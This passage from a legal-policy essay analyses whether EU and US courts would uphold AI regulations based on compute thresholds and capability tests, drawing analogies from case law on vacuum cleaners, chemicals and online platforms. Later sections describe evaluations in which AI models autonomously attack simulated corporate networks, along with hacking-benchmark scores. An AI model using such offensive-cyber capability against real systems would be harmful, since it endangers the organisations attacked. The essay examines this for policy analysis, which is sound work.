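Leaving out the dust made the empty test repeatable but also unrepresentative. Adding dust made the test more realistic but required choices about how much to use and when to stop. Repeatability and realism do not always conflict, but conditions vary in real use, and a laboratory has to remove some of those conditions or hold them constant to get the same result twice.

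The AI equivalent of the empty test is a benchmark with fixed questions, one attempt at each and no internet access. Several weeks of work by experts with hacking tools would be closer to a real attack, but another team might get a very different result. Deciding when to stop is a similar problem too, because if each team works until it runs out of ideas, some models will be tested with more effort than others.

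A standard load is a partial solution. Every vacuum cleaner would be tested with the same amount of dust, adjusted for size if necessary. For AI models, a regulator could specify the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power, based on what a plausible attacker would have. The regulator would still have to defend its choice of load, and might need to change it as attackers' tools improved.

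What a court requires of a test depends on the wording of the law behind it. Courts rejected the crash-dummy test in *Chrysler* because the statute required objective standards, and the vacuum cleaner test because the directive required information about actual use. If a legislature requires a test to be both objective and representative of actual use before anyone has developed such a test, the regulator may have no lawful test to adopt. A legislature could avoid this by letting the regulator use the most representative test that meets a stated level of repeatability. It could also allow a temporary test, with a deadline for replacing it.

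### When the legislature chooses the test

An unrepresentative test can survive judicial review if the legislature itself prescribed it. A 2014 EU directive limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It requires laboratories to measure these emissions using named standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the ISO tests, a machine smokes the cigarette while tiny holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers partly cover these holes with their lips and fingers, so they may inhale much more than the machine records.

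Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that tries to prevent youth smoking, asked the Dutch authorities to remove filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits in real use. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and Others* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the directive allowed only the ISO method and that this choice was valid. The objection closely resembled Dyson's, but the cigarette test was in the directive itself, so there was no parent law for it to violate. The foundation had to argue that the directive conflicted with higher rules, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Court found no conflict.

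The foundation had more success with its second objection, that the ISO standards were not in the EU's Official Journal and that ISO charges for copies. The Court accepted that a directive can refer to such standards, and held that they bind companies that can obtain the official text through their national standards bodies. But under the principle of legal certainty, the standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them. The Dutch court therefore had to decide, without relying on the ISO clause, whether the way laboratories measured emissions complied with the rest of the directive.

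By analogy, an EU law could probably bind AI developers to a privately owned testing method if they could all buy it. Binding them to a method they could not see would be harder, although *Rookpreventie* did not address a secret test. A consumer group that had no access to the method might be free to argue that a different test showed that a model was dangerous.

In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, a 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in giving two non-profit groups access to European standards that formed part of EU law.

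### A study of clogged lungs

The litigation over titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys, shows that a rule can fail because of one study. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify the substance as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The following year, the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee recommended the weaker label "suspected carcinogen". The Commission followed that advice for powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres or less across.

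The committee relied heavily on an experiment in which animals inhaled the powder and developed lung tumours. But if their lungs contained too much powder, the tumours might have resulted from clogging, which would make the study a poor guide to whether titanium dioxide causes cancer. The committee therefore estimated how much space the powder had taken up in the lungs. That estimate depended on the powder's density, because a given weight of powder takes up twice the space if it is half as dense.

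The committee used the density of separate particles to calculate how much of the lungs the powder would fill. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense, so the powder would have filled more of the lungs than the committee calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) explains that the General Court found it implausible that the overload in the study was acceptable. The Commission adopted the committee's conclusion and made the same manifest error.

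France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta recommended in an independent opinion that the Court of Justice overturn the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*. The Court agreed with part of her criticism but upheld the annulment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the General Court went too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account, because it had not examined how clumping might affect its calculation. This omission was enough to justify the annulment.

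These two kinds of review are hard to separate, because a judge cannot call clumping relevant without accepting some science about how it changes the volume of a powder. The distinction is still useful to regulators. If the committee had investigated the clumps and given a plausible reason for keeping its density value, the judges would have had much less room to intervene.

A similar problem could affect a decision that relied mainly on one AI benchmark. Suppose a developer produced evidence that the benchmark's questions had leaked into its model's training data. A regulator that ignored this evidence would be vulnerable to legal challenge. But if it checked the training data, ran new questions and found that the scores hardly changed, a court would probably accept its conclusion even if the developer's experts disagreed.

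### Is the danger in the thing itself?

In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the titanium dioxide classification on a second ground. EU law allows a cancer classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The judges read this literally, as a property that a substance has "in and of itself". Here the danger arose only from particles of a certain size and form, and only when people inhaled enough of them to overload their lungs. A note in the regulation said that the hazard arose when dust seriously impaired the lungs' ability to clear particles, and the committee had called the toxicity non-intrinsic "in a classical sense".

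Ćapeta rejected this narrow reading. She thought that a hazard could be intrinsic even if it came from a particular form or physical state of a substance. The Court of Justice did not decide the point, because the omission about clumping was enough to settle the case. The narrow reading therefore still rests on the General Court's judgment, and a court could reach a different result in a later case.

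The same argument would arise if an AI law covered only a model's "intrinsic" capabilities. A model might fail to attack a network on its own but succeed when testers connected it to hacking software and let it try a hundred times. Its developer would say the danger came from the software and the repeated attempts. A regulator might answer that the same tools would not have worked with a weaker model. Lawmakers could largely avoid this dispute by writing the law to cover what a model can do with specified or reasonably foreseeable tools.

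### A formula that ignored solubility

The Commission must still consider relevant facts when it applies a formula written into EU law. It classified a high-temperature form of coal-tar pitch, a solid residue used to make electrodes, as toxic to aquatic life, using a method in the EU's chemicals regulation for substances with several constituents. The method multiplies the share of each highly toxic constituent by a factor for its toxicity and adds up the results. A substance qualifies for the classification if the total reaches 25%.

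The calculation treated all the toxic constituents as if they would dissolve in water. They made up about 9.2% of the pitch, but at most 0.0014% of the pitch could dissolve. The General Court annulled this part of the classification in 2015. Lexgo's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission* reports that the judges found a manifest error because the Commission had ignored the pitch's low solubility and assumed that all its constituents would dissolve.

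On appeal, the Commission argued that the prescribed formula did not include the solubility of the substance as a whole. The Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017). It held that the regulation did not prohibit the Commission from considering facts outside the formula, and that the Commission's duty of care required it to consider all relevant facts. The court did not hold that the pitch was harmless or decide how it should be classified.

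An AI benchmark could contain a similar mistake. Suppose a regulator scored a model separately on finding a flaw in a network, breaking in, and avoiding detection, then added the scores to estimate its ability to carry out a full attack. That estimate would be sound only if the model could combine the steps. If the developer showed that its model lost track of the task after the first step, the regulator would need to consider that evidence, even if the formula did not account for it. *Bilbaina* would help the developer less if the legislature had expressly made the formula conclusive.

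### Classification without a direct test

EU courts do not require a separate test of every product. In *Nickel Institute* (2011), an industry association challenged the classification of nickel carbonates and other nickel compounds as dangerous. The Commission did not have a full set of tests for each compound. Experts had instead used "read-across", which infers a substance's properties from data on similar substances, and had grouped the compounds partly by how well they dissolved in water.

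The association argued that the Commission had to assess the intrinsic properties of each compound. The Court of Justice upheld the classifications. It found that read-across was a recognised scientific method, that EU law allowed experts to use it, and that specialists had discussed its application to nickel. The Commission had broad discretion because the subject was technically complex, and the association had not shown a manifest error.

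*Nickel Institute* suggests that EU courts would sometimes let a regulator rely on expert comparison instead of a direct, reproducible measurement. For instance, the regulator might treat a slightly modified version of a dangerous model as dangerous too. But the experts would have to identify similarities that are relevant to the danger, as solubility was for nickel. Two AI models of the same size may have very different abilities if trained on different data. The regulator would also have to answer specific evidence that the comparison was wrong, such as test results showing that the modification had removed the dangerous capability.

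## Could the EU defend classifying a model as a systemic risk?

The EU could probably defend a classification based on the AI Act's computing threshold. Its courts have upheld similar presumptions in laws on large online platforms, and the developer has to prove that its model is an exception. A classification based on the Commission's own assessment of a model would be harder to defend, because the Commission would need evidence to support it.

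### How the Act classifies a model

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

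Under the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, developers who sign it should consider a model's propensities, such as power-seeking, when they assess systemic risks, although the definitions do not mention dispositions.

Article 51 provides two routes to classification. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That total includes operations used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before release, according to Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble. The Commission can also designate a model individually if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

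Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). A developer that relied only on safeguards, such as training a powerful model to refuse dangerous requests, would therefore have a weaker case.

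Because developers can estimate computing power before training, the deadline can fall before they have a finished model to test. According to Recital 111, a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after release. Yet Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission designated individually. A developer whose model fell under the presumption could still send the Commission new test results, but the article doesn't require the Commission to consider them.

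### Duties, tests and fines

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not set a minimum score that models must reach. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and misuse, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises.

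The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can run its own tests under Article 92. It may do so to check a developer's compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model that is already classified as a systemic risk. The second ground doesn't cover an unclassified model. To test one, the AI Office would probably have to say it was checking whether the developer should have notified the Commission, or use the public version as any customer could.

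Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A court would therefore probably treat such a request as an act the developer can challenge.

Under Article 93, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation before it can request mitigation. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably use the principle of proportionality to demand solid evidence for withdrawal too.

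The EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. When reviewing a classification, they can only uphold or annul the Commission's decision.

### The rules adopted in 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it will use them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

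The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which protects secret test questions. The Commission may then hold the only complete record of the test, so its record-keeping would matter a great deal in a later dispute about elicitation.

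Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they agree not to share it, even with the developer. This resembles the protective orders that American courts use for secret evidence. The right of access excludes internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel, so the developer and the Commission could disagree over whether a test transcript was evidence or an internal document. If the findings relied on the transcript, the developer would have a strong claim to see it.

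These rules cover evaluations and fines. They do not set out a procedure for designating a model.

In August the Commission also put ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists it as a "very large online search engine". That law also regulates systemic risks, but it identifies the largest services by their number of users, so the Commission did not have to measure what OpenAI's models can do.

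### TikTok and the burden of proof

The closest precedent for the AI Act's presumption is in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position. None of these can be measured directly, so the DMA presumes them from figures. For example, it presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

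ByteDance, which owns TikTok, passed the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance argued that it was nevertheless an exception, partly because its EU revenue was low and its market value came mainly from China. It also argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission investigate further. In *ByteDance v Commission*, the General Court (2024) upheld the designation and required arguments that called the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility".

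The judgment also protects companies in one respect, by barring the Commission from ignoring an argument merely because it contains no figures. The evidence only has to relate directly to the presumption. The judges pointed out that a stricter reading would make one of the presumptions impossible to rebut. They also noted that the DMA excludes arguments about economic efficiency.

By analogy, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could submit low benchmark scores and experts' descriptions of where the model fails. It probably couldn't rely on the model's value to medical research, because that value doesn't show whether the model is among the most capable.

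ByteDance appealed and, according to Wolters Kluwer, argued at the May 2026 hearing that the General Court's standard would make rebuttal excessively difficult. On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi recommended that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal, though the opinion does not bind the Court. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require companies to submit "genuinely compelling" arguments with the notification. If a company met that standard, the Commission would have to open an investigation before rejecting its arguments.

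Schrepel criticizes this approach. In ordinary EU competition law, the authority has to prove its case, and a company can bring new evidence to court. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling.

The General Court nevertheless kept to this approach in *Case T-1078/23* (2026), in which Meta challenged its designation for services including Messenger. The law firm De Bandt reports that the court again stressed the high evidentiary threshold and found Meta's arguments about Messenger insufficient.

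An AI developer could point out that the General Court based its strict standard on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and that the AI Act contains only the first. I don't expect this to help much, though the argument is open. In the DMA, "manifestly" describes what a company must show to get a fuller investigation. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage and requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, which may be harder.

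Biondi's rule on timing would be harsher for AI developers than for platforms. A platform knows its user numbers when it notifies, but an AI developer may not yet have a model to test. The Court could reasonably treat the AI Act differently for that reason.

### Counting users and counting operations

A numerical threshold still leaves room for disputes about how to count. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and lets other merchants sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated that about 30 million of them counted toward the threshold, based on the other merchants' share of sales.

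In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the General Court upheld the designation. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other merchants' offers, so the Commission was entitled to count every visitor. The court also rejected the complaint that the counting rules were too vague for legal certainty.

An AI developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose it recorded 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for a project but said that 4 × 10²⁴ of them went into abandoned experiments that contributed nothing to the final model. If it had kept no separate records of those experiments, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count the whole amount.

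In *Amazon v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the law infringed fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and that marketplaces did not pose the systemic risks the law was meant to address. The General Court held that the legislature had made no manifest error, since a very large marketplace could expose much of the population to illegal products. By that reasoning, the EU would not have to prove that danger begins at exactly 10²⁵ operations, or that every model above that level is dangerous.

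Both companies have appealed, and the Commission has cross-appealed in Amazon's case, according to Peers. The Court of Justice could still change these rules.

*Amazon* would help the EU less if the AI threshold became outdated. Courts generally judge a law's validity on what the legislature knew when it acted, but Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites an estimate that about 25 models had passed 10²⁵ operations. If hundreds pass it, they cannot all be among "the most advanced". A developer could then accept that the original number was reasonable and argue that the Commission had failed to update it.

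### A calculation in the wrong kind of act

In September 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the fees that Meta and TikTok pay for supervision as very large platforms (*Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission*). The fees depend partly on user numbers, which the Commission had estimated with a common method attached to its individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation and should have been set out in a delegated act.

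A delegated act is a general measure by which the Commission supplements or amends minor parts of a law, and the Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act applies a law in a uniform way, under the supervision of a committee of national officials. The distinction determines who can stop the Commission. The companies still had to pay, because the court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

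Under the AI Act, the Commission must adopt delegated acts to change the computing threshold or add benchmarks. Suppose it instead announced in guidelines that any model scoring above 70% on a certain test had high-impact capabilities, and applied that cutoff automatically. Even if the test was excellent, a developer could argue, as Meta and TikTok did, that the rule was in the wrong kind of act. The Commission would be safer if it treated the score as one piece of evidence and assessed each model individually.

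A delegated act cannot change a law's essential elements, and the Commission overstepped that limit in Dyson's case. The Commission could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, but it might not have the power to replace the threshold with a test of whether a model tends to deceive, because the Act defines systemic risk through capabilities.

The 2026 procedural rules may be vulnerable to a similar objection. They let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding of an infringement. But the rules are an implementing act, and the provisions they cite as their legal basis authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue that those provisions don't cover a power to block a model. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's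 sale and that the rules merely provide for urgent cases. That reply has some force, but Article 93 refers to requests and doesn't mention acting on a preliminary finding.

### Reasons and the right to be heard

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against it. The institution must also give reasons that let the company understand the decision and a court review it. These duties apply to designations even though the 2026 procedural rules do not cover designations.

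Article 94 of the AI Act adds safeguards from EU product-safety law. A measure must state its exact grounds, and the company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company must get a chance to respond soon afterwards. In a case under the DMA, ByteDance replied to the Commission's preliminary views within a week, and the General Court rejected the company's claim that the Commission had infringed its rights of defence.

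When a company was wrongly denied a chance to comment before a decision, EU courts usually annul the decision only if the company's comments might have changed the outcome. An AI developer would therefore need to identify what it would have said, for example that the testers had used an outdated version of its model.

Technius, which runs the adult video site Stripchat, also raised these rights when it challenged its designation as a very large platform. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard among the issues. The company lost in October 2026, but the General Court had let the case continue even though the Commission had already dropped the designation. That could help a developer whose model became obsolete during its own challenge.

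### The presumption or an individual assessment?

The Commission could give short reasons for a decision under the presumption. It would state how many operations the training used and explain why the developer's evidence did not make the model an exception. The developer could dispute the count, the rejection of its evidence or the validity of the threshold, but *Zalando*, *ByteDance* and *Amazon* would make each of those arguments difficult.

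When the Commission designates a model individually, it has to make the case itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria that it must take into account:

- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
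- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Carey objects that the Act does not say how to weigh these criteria, or whether the Commission can use only some of them. It seems that the Commission must consider them all, because the annex says it "shall take into account" the list. If it ignored one, the developer could argue that it had failed to consider a relevant factor, the kind of omission that defeated the classification of titanium dioxide. The lack of weights makes the result hard for a developer to predict, but it also gives the Commission discretion, which judges would review mainly for manifest error.

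Suppose a developer trained a small model using 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and it matched the leading models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The presumption of systemic risk would not apply, but the Commission could cite the test results, the model's autonomy and its access to hacking tools, and explain why these outweighed its small size. The designation would have a good chance of surviving review if independent laboratories had reproduced the results. It would not have a good chance if the Commission only stated, without explanation, that the model was "equivalent" to larger ones.

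A designation based mostly on popularity would be harder to defend. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 supports counting reach as an alternative to capability. But Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of a widely used but mediocre model could argue that the model did not pose that kind of risk.

### Is the definition too vague?

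Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it measures advanced models against other advanced models. The definition doesn't identify the dangerous abilities or specify how close a model must come to the most advanced ones. Carey also argues that the computing threshold is based on earlier models and gives developers little guidance about the risks they are supposed to prevent.

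Some of this criticism is too strong. Carey says that the threshold rests on a false assumption that models below it pose no systemic risk, but the Act allows the Commission to designate smaller models because they might. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. And however well the threshold measures danger, it makes it fairly clear when developers have to notify the Commission.

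The best defence of the relative definition is that a fixed list of capabilities would soon be out of date. EU courts also accept general terms in laws addressed to professionals, who can take expert advice. In *Rosneft* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that sanctions on the Russian oil industry could carry criminal penalties even though courts had not yet clarified some of the sanctions' terms. A challenge to the whole definition would probably fail for similar reasons.

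The definition is weakest when a model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it. Article 51 classifies a model automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, so the developer must decide whether its model matches "the most advanced" models. The Act does not specify whether a model is a match if it equals the leaders in mathematics, trails them in cyberattacks and scores 90% as well overall. If the Commission fined the developer for failing to notify it, the developer would have a good argument that it had not been negligent. The Commission could avoid that problem by designating the model first and imposing a fine only if the developer then failed to comply. It could also use a delegated act to name the benchmarks and scores that count.

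## How objective are compute thresholds and capability tests?

A compute threshold is about as objective as a legal criterion for AI can be, but by December 2026 some of the most capable models fell below California's threshold. Capability tests come closer to measuring the dangers that worry lawmakers, but their scores depend heavily on testers' choices. A written protocol can settle many of those choices, but the test may still be unrealistic.

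### Compute, capability and risk

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several things a definition could measure. Lawmakers ultimately care about risk. Capabilities are a proxy for risk, and training compute is a proxy for capabilities. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, capabilities are harder, and risk is the hardest because it also depends on who uses the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves.

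The paper warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to come "untethered" from their purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. For example, a developer who wants to avoid a legal duty has a reason to train just below the threshold. The other cause is better algorithms, which let developers get more capability from the same number of operations even when no one is trying to avoid the rule.

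A definition based directly on risk would avoid this problem and could exempt a powerful model that was demonstrably safe, but a regulator would then have to measure the risk. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the threshold. That limited role would also make a crude threshold easier to defend in court, because crossing it would only require a developer to test its model, not bar the developer from selling it.

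### Claude models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

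SB 53 sets its threshold at the same 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anthropic's figure also includes training after the first stage, according to a clarification backslashN cites. The two counts therefore seem comparable, and most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition.

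The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement about most of its Claude models this year is consistent with Mythos and Fable, its largest models, having exceeded the threshold. Anthropic would then still have to publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents apply only to frontier models, so a capable model below the threshold triggers neither. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the real example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which he said fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone.

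There is also some room for argument about how to count operations. SB 53 treats every integer or floating-point operation alike, but chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Two developers could run the same chips for the same time and record 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit and 1.4 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit, on opposite sides of the threshold. SB 53 also doesn't mention the operations that a large model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, whereas the preamble to the EU's AI Act includes them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, had a similar problem defining which computing work improves AI capabilities. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification and preferred to count too much rather than too little. A legislature could settle most of these questions with a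 page of counting rules. Until it does, a developer near the threshold has a fair-notice argument much like the one Chrysler won over the position of a test block.

Training compute can be an objective measure and still be hard for outsiders to check. Laboratories usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the company's Opus 4 models, but concluded from the statement that some of them had probably used less than a third of that. To enforce the threshold, a state would need the developer's own records.

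IT之家 reports that McCandlish expected Anthropic's proposed compute threshold of 10²⁵ to affect the company more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more models, but algorithmic improvements would still make it outdated. Nesov guesses that the improvements of 2026 were equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute. If that happened every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset a little over two years of improvements.

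Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories set themselves common limits based partly on this number. Pretraining loss tracks a model's abilities more closely than compute does, and anyone with the model and the same text can recalculate it. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A law that used loss alone would not account for what the model learned in that stage.

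### Can a number become irrational?

A court can strike down a numerical limit even when compliance is easy to measure. The FCC once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers, because it had calculated that a larger company could kill a new channel by refusing to carry it. In *Comcast Corp. v. FCC* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down the limit because the FCC had not adequately accounted for satellite companies, which by then gave new channels another way to reach viewers.

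An agency can also lose in court for refusing to revisit an old rule. The Department of Agriculture's rules against injuring show horses allowed trainers to use certain chains and other devices on the animals' legs, but research at Auburn University later suggested that some of these devices caused harm. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the same court held that the department had not adequately explained why it wouldn't start a new rulemaking. If a federal agency had adopted a 10²⁶ threshold, a petitioner could cite Kaplan's figures in a request to change it, and the agency would have to give a reasoned answer.

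Statutes are much harder to attack this way. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent control in Washington, the Supreme Court said that a law can become invalid if the facts that justified it change. But courts rarely go that far, and they let legislatures draw rough lines. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Court upheld a rule that made state police officers retire at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a medical examination four months before he turned 50, and the state could have kept testing him, but the Court reasoned that fitness tends to decline with age and that the state didn't have to use the more precise method. A legislature that chooses compute thresholds over capability tests is making much the same choice.

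Agencies get some of this leeway too. In *WJG Telephone Co. v. FCC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency may not pluck a number "out of thin air", but it accepted a figure that reflected informed judgment. An agency would need evidence that danger rises somewhere around its threshold, but it wouldn't have to prove that 10²⁶ operations was a better threshold than 9 × 10²⁵.

Kaplan's disclosure is also little help to the companies most likely to sue. It shows that the threshold misses capable models, but a developer above the threshold wants to show that its own model is harmless. The complaint that a law spares a competitor is weak against an economic regulation, though it could be stronger in a free-speech case. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state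 had left other violent media alone. If a court reviewed SB 53's publication duties that strictly, a company could use the Claude figures to argue that the law misses much of the danger it is supposed to address.

### What moves a capability score

An expert witness for a developer would probably start with elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out what a model can do. In December 2024, the non-profit Palisade Research reported solving 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, with ordinary prompting, standard tools and repeated attempts. Two earlier teams had published scores of 29% and 72%. The teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the difference, but a regulator that relied on the 29% score would have badly underestimated what models could soon do.

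A model's score also depends on its computing budget during the test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on attacks against simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau.

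The number of attempts also affects the result. In AISI's April 2026 test, Mythos completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a laboratory that tried once would have missed the capability 70% of the time, while one that tried ten times and counted any success would have missed it less than 3% of the time. A regulator could reasonably prefer the second method, since attackers can also try again. The developer's expert would answer that a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders.

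Leaked test questions usually raise scores. SWE-bench is a set of real software faults for models to repair. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models only the written description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for software projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models partly remembered the answers, though the outside projects may also have been harder.

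Faulty marking can also lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that experts had screened for quality. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its ability.

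Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the test can no longer separate them. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, an older benchmark from the evaluator METR has "mostly saturated" too. That benchmark estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time.

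Saturation is less of a problem for a legal threshold than for a ranking of models. If a law covers every model that scores above 20%, it doesn't matter that the best models all score 100%. The threshold would still catch dangerous models regardless of how much computing power they took to train, which is an advantage over a compute threshold. But once nearly every new model scores above the threshold, the test no longer helps a regulator decide which ones deserve attention, and any duties it triggers fall on almost the whole industry.

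### The December 2026 network test

AISI's most demanding test to date, Zero Energy, shows how these problems combine. It is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier simulated network, it had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems without human help.

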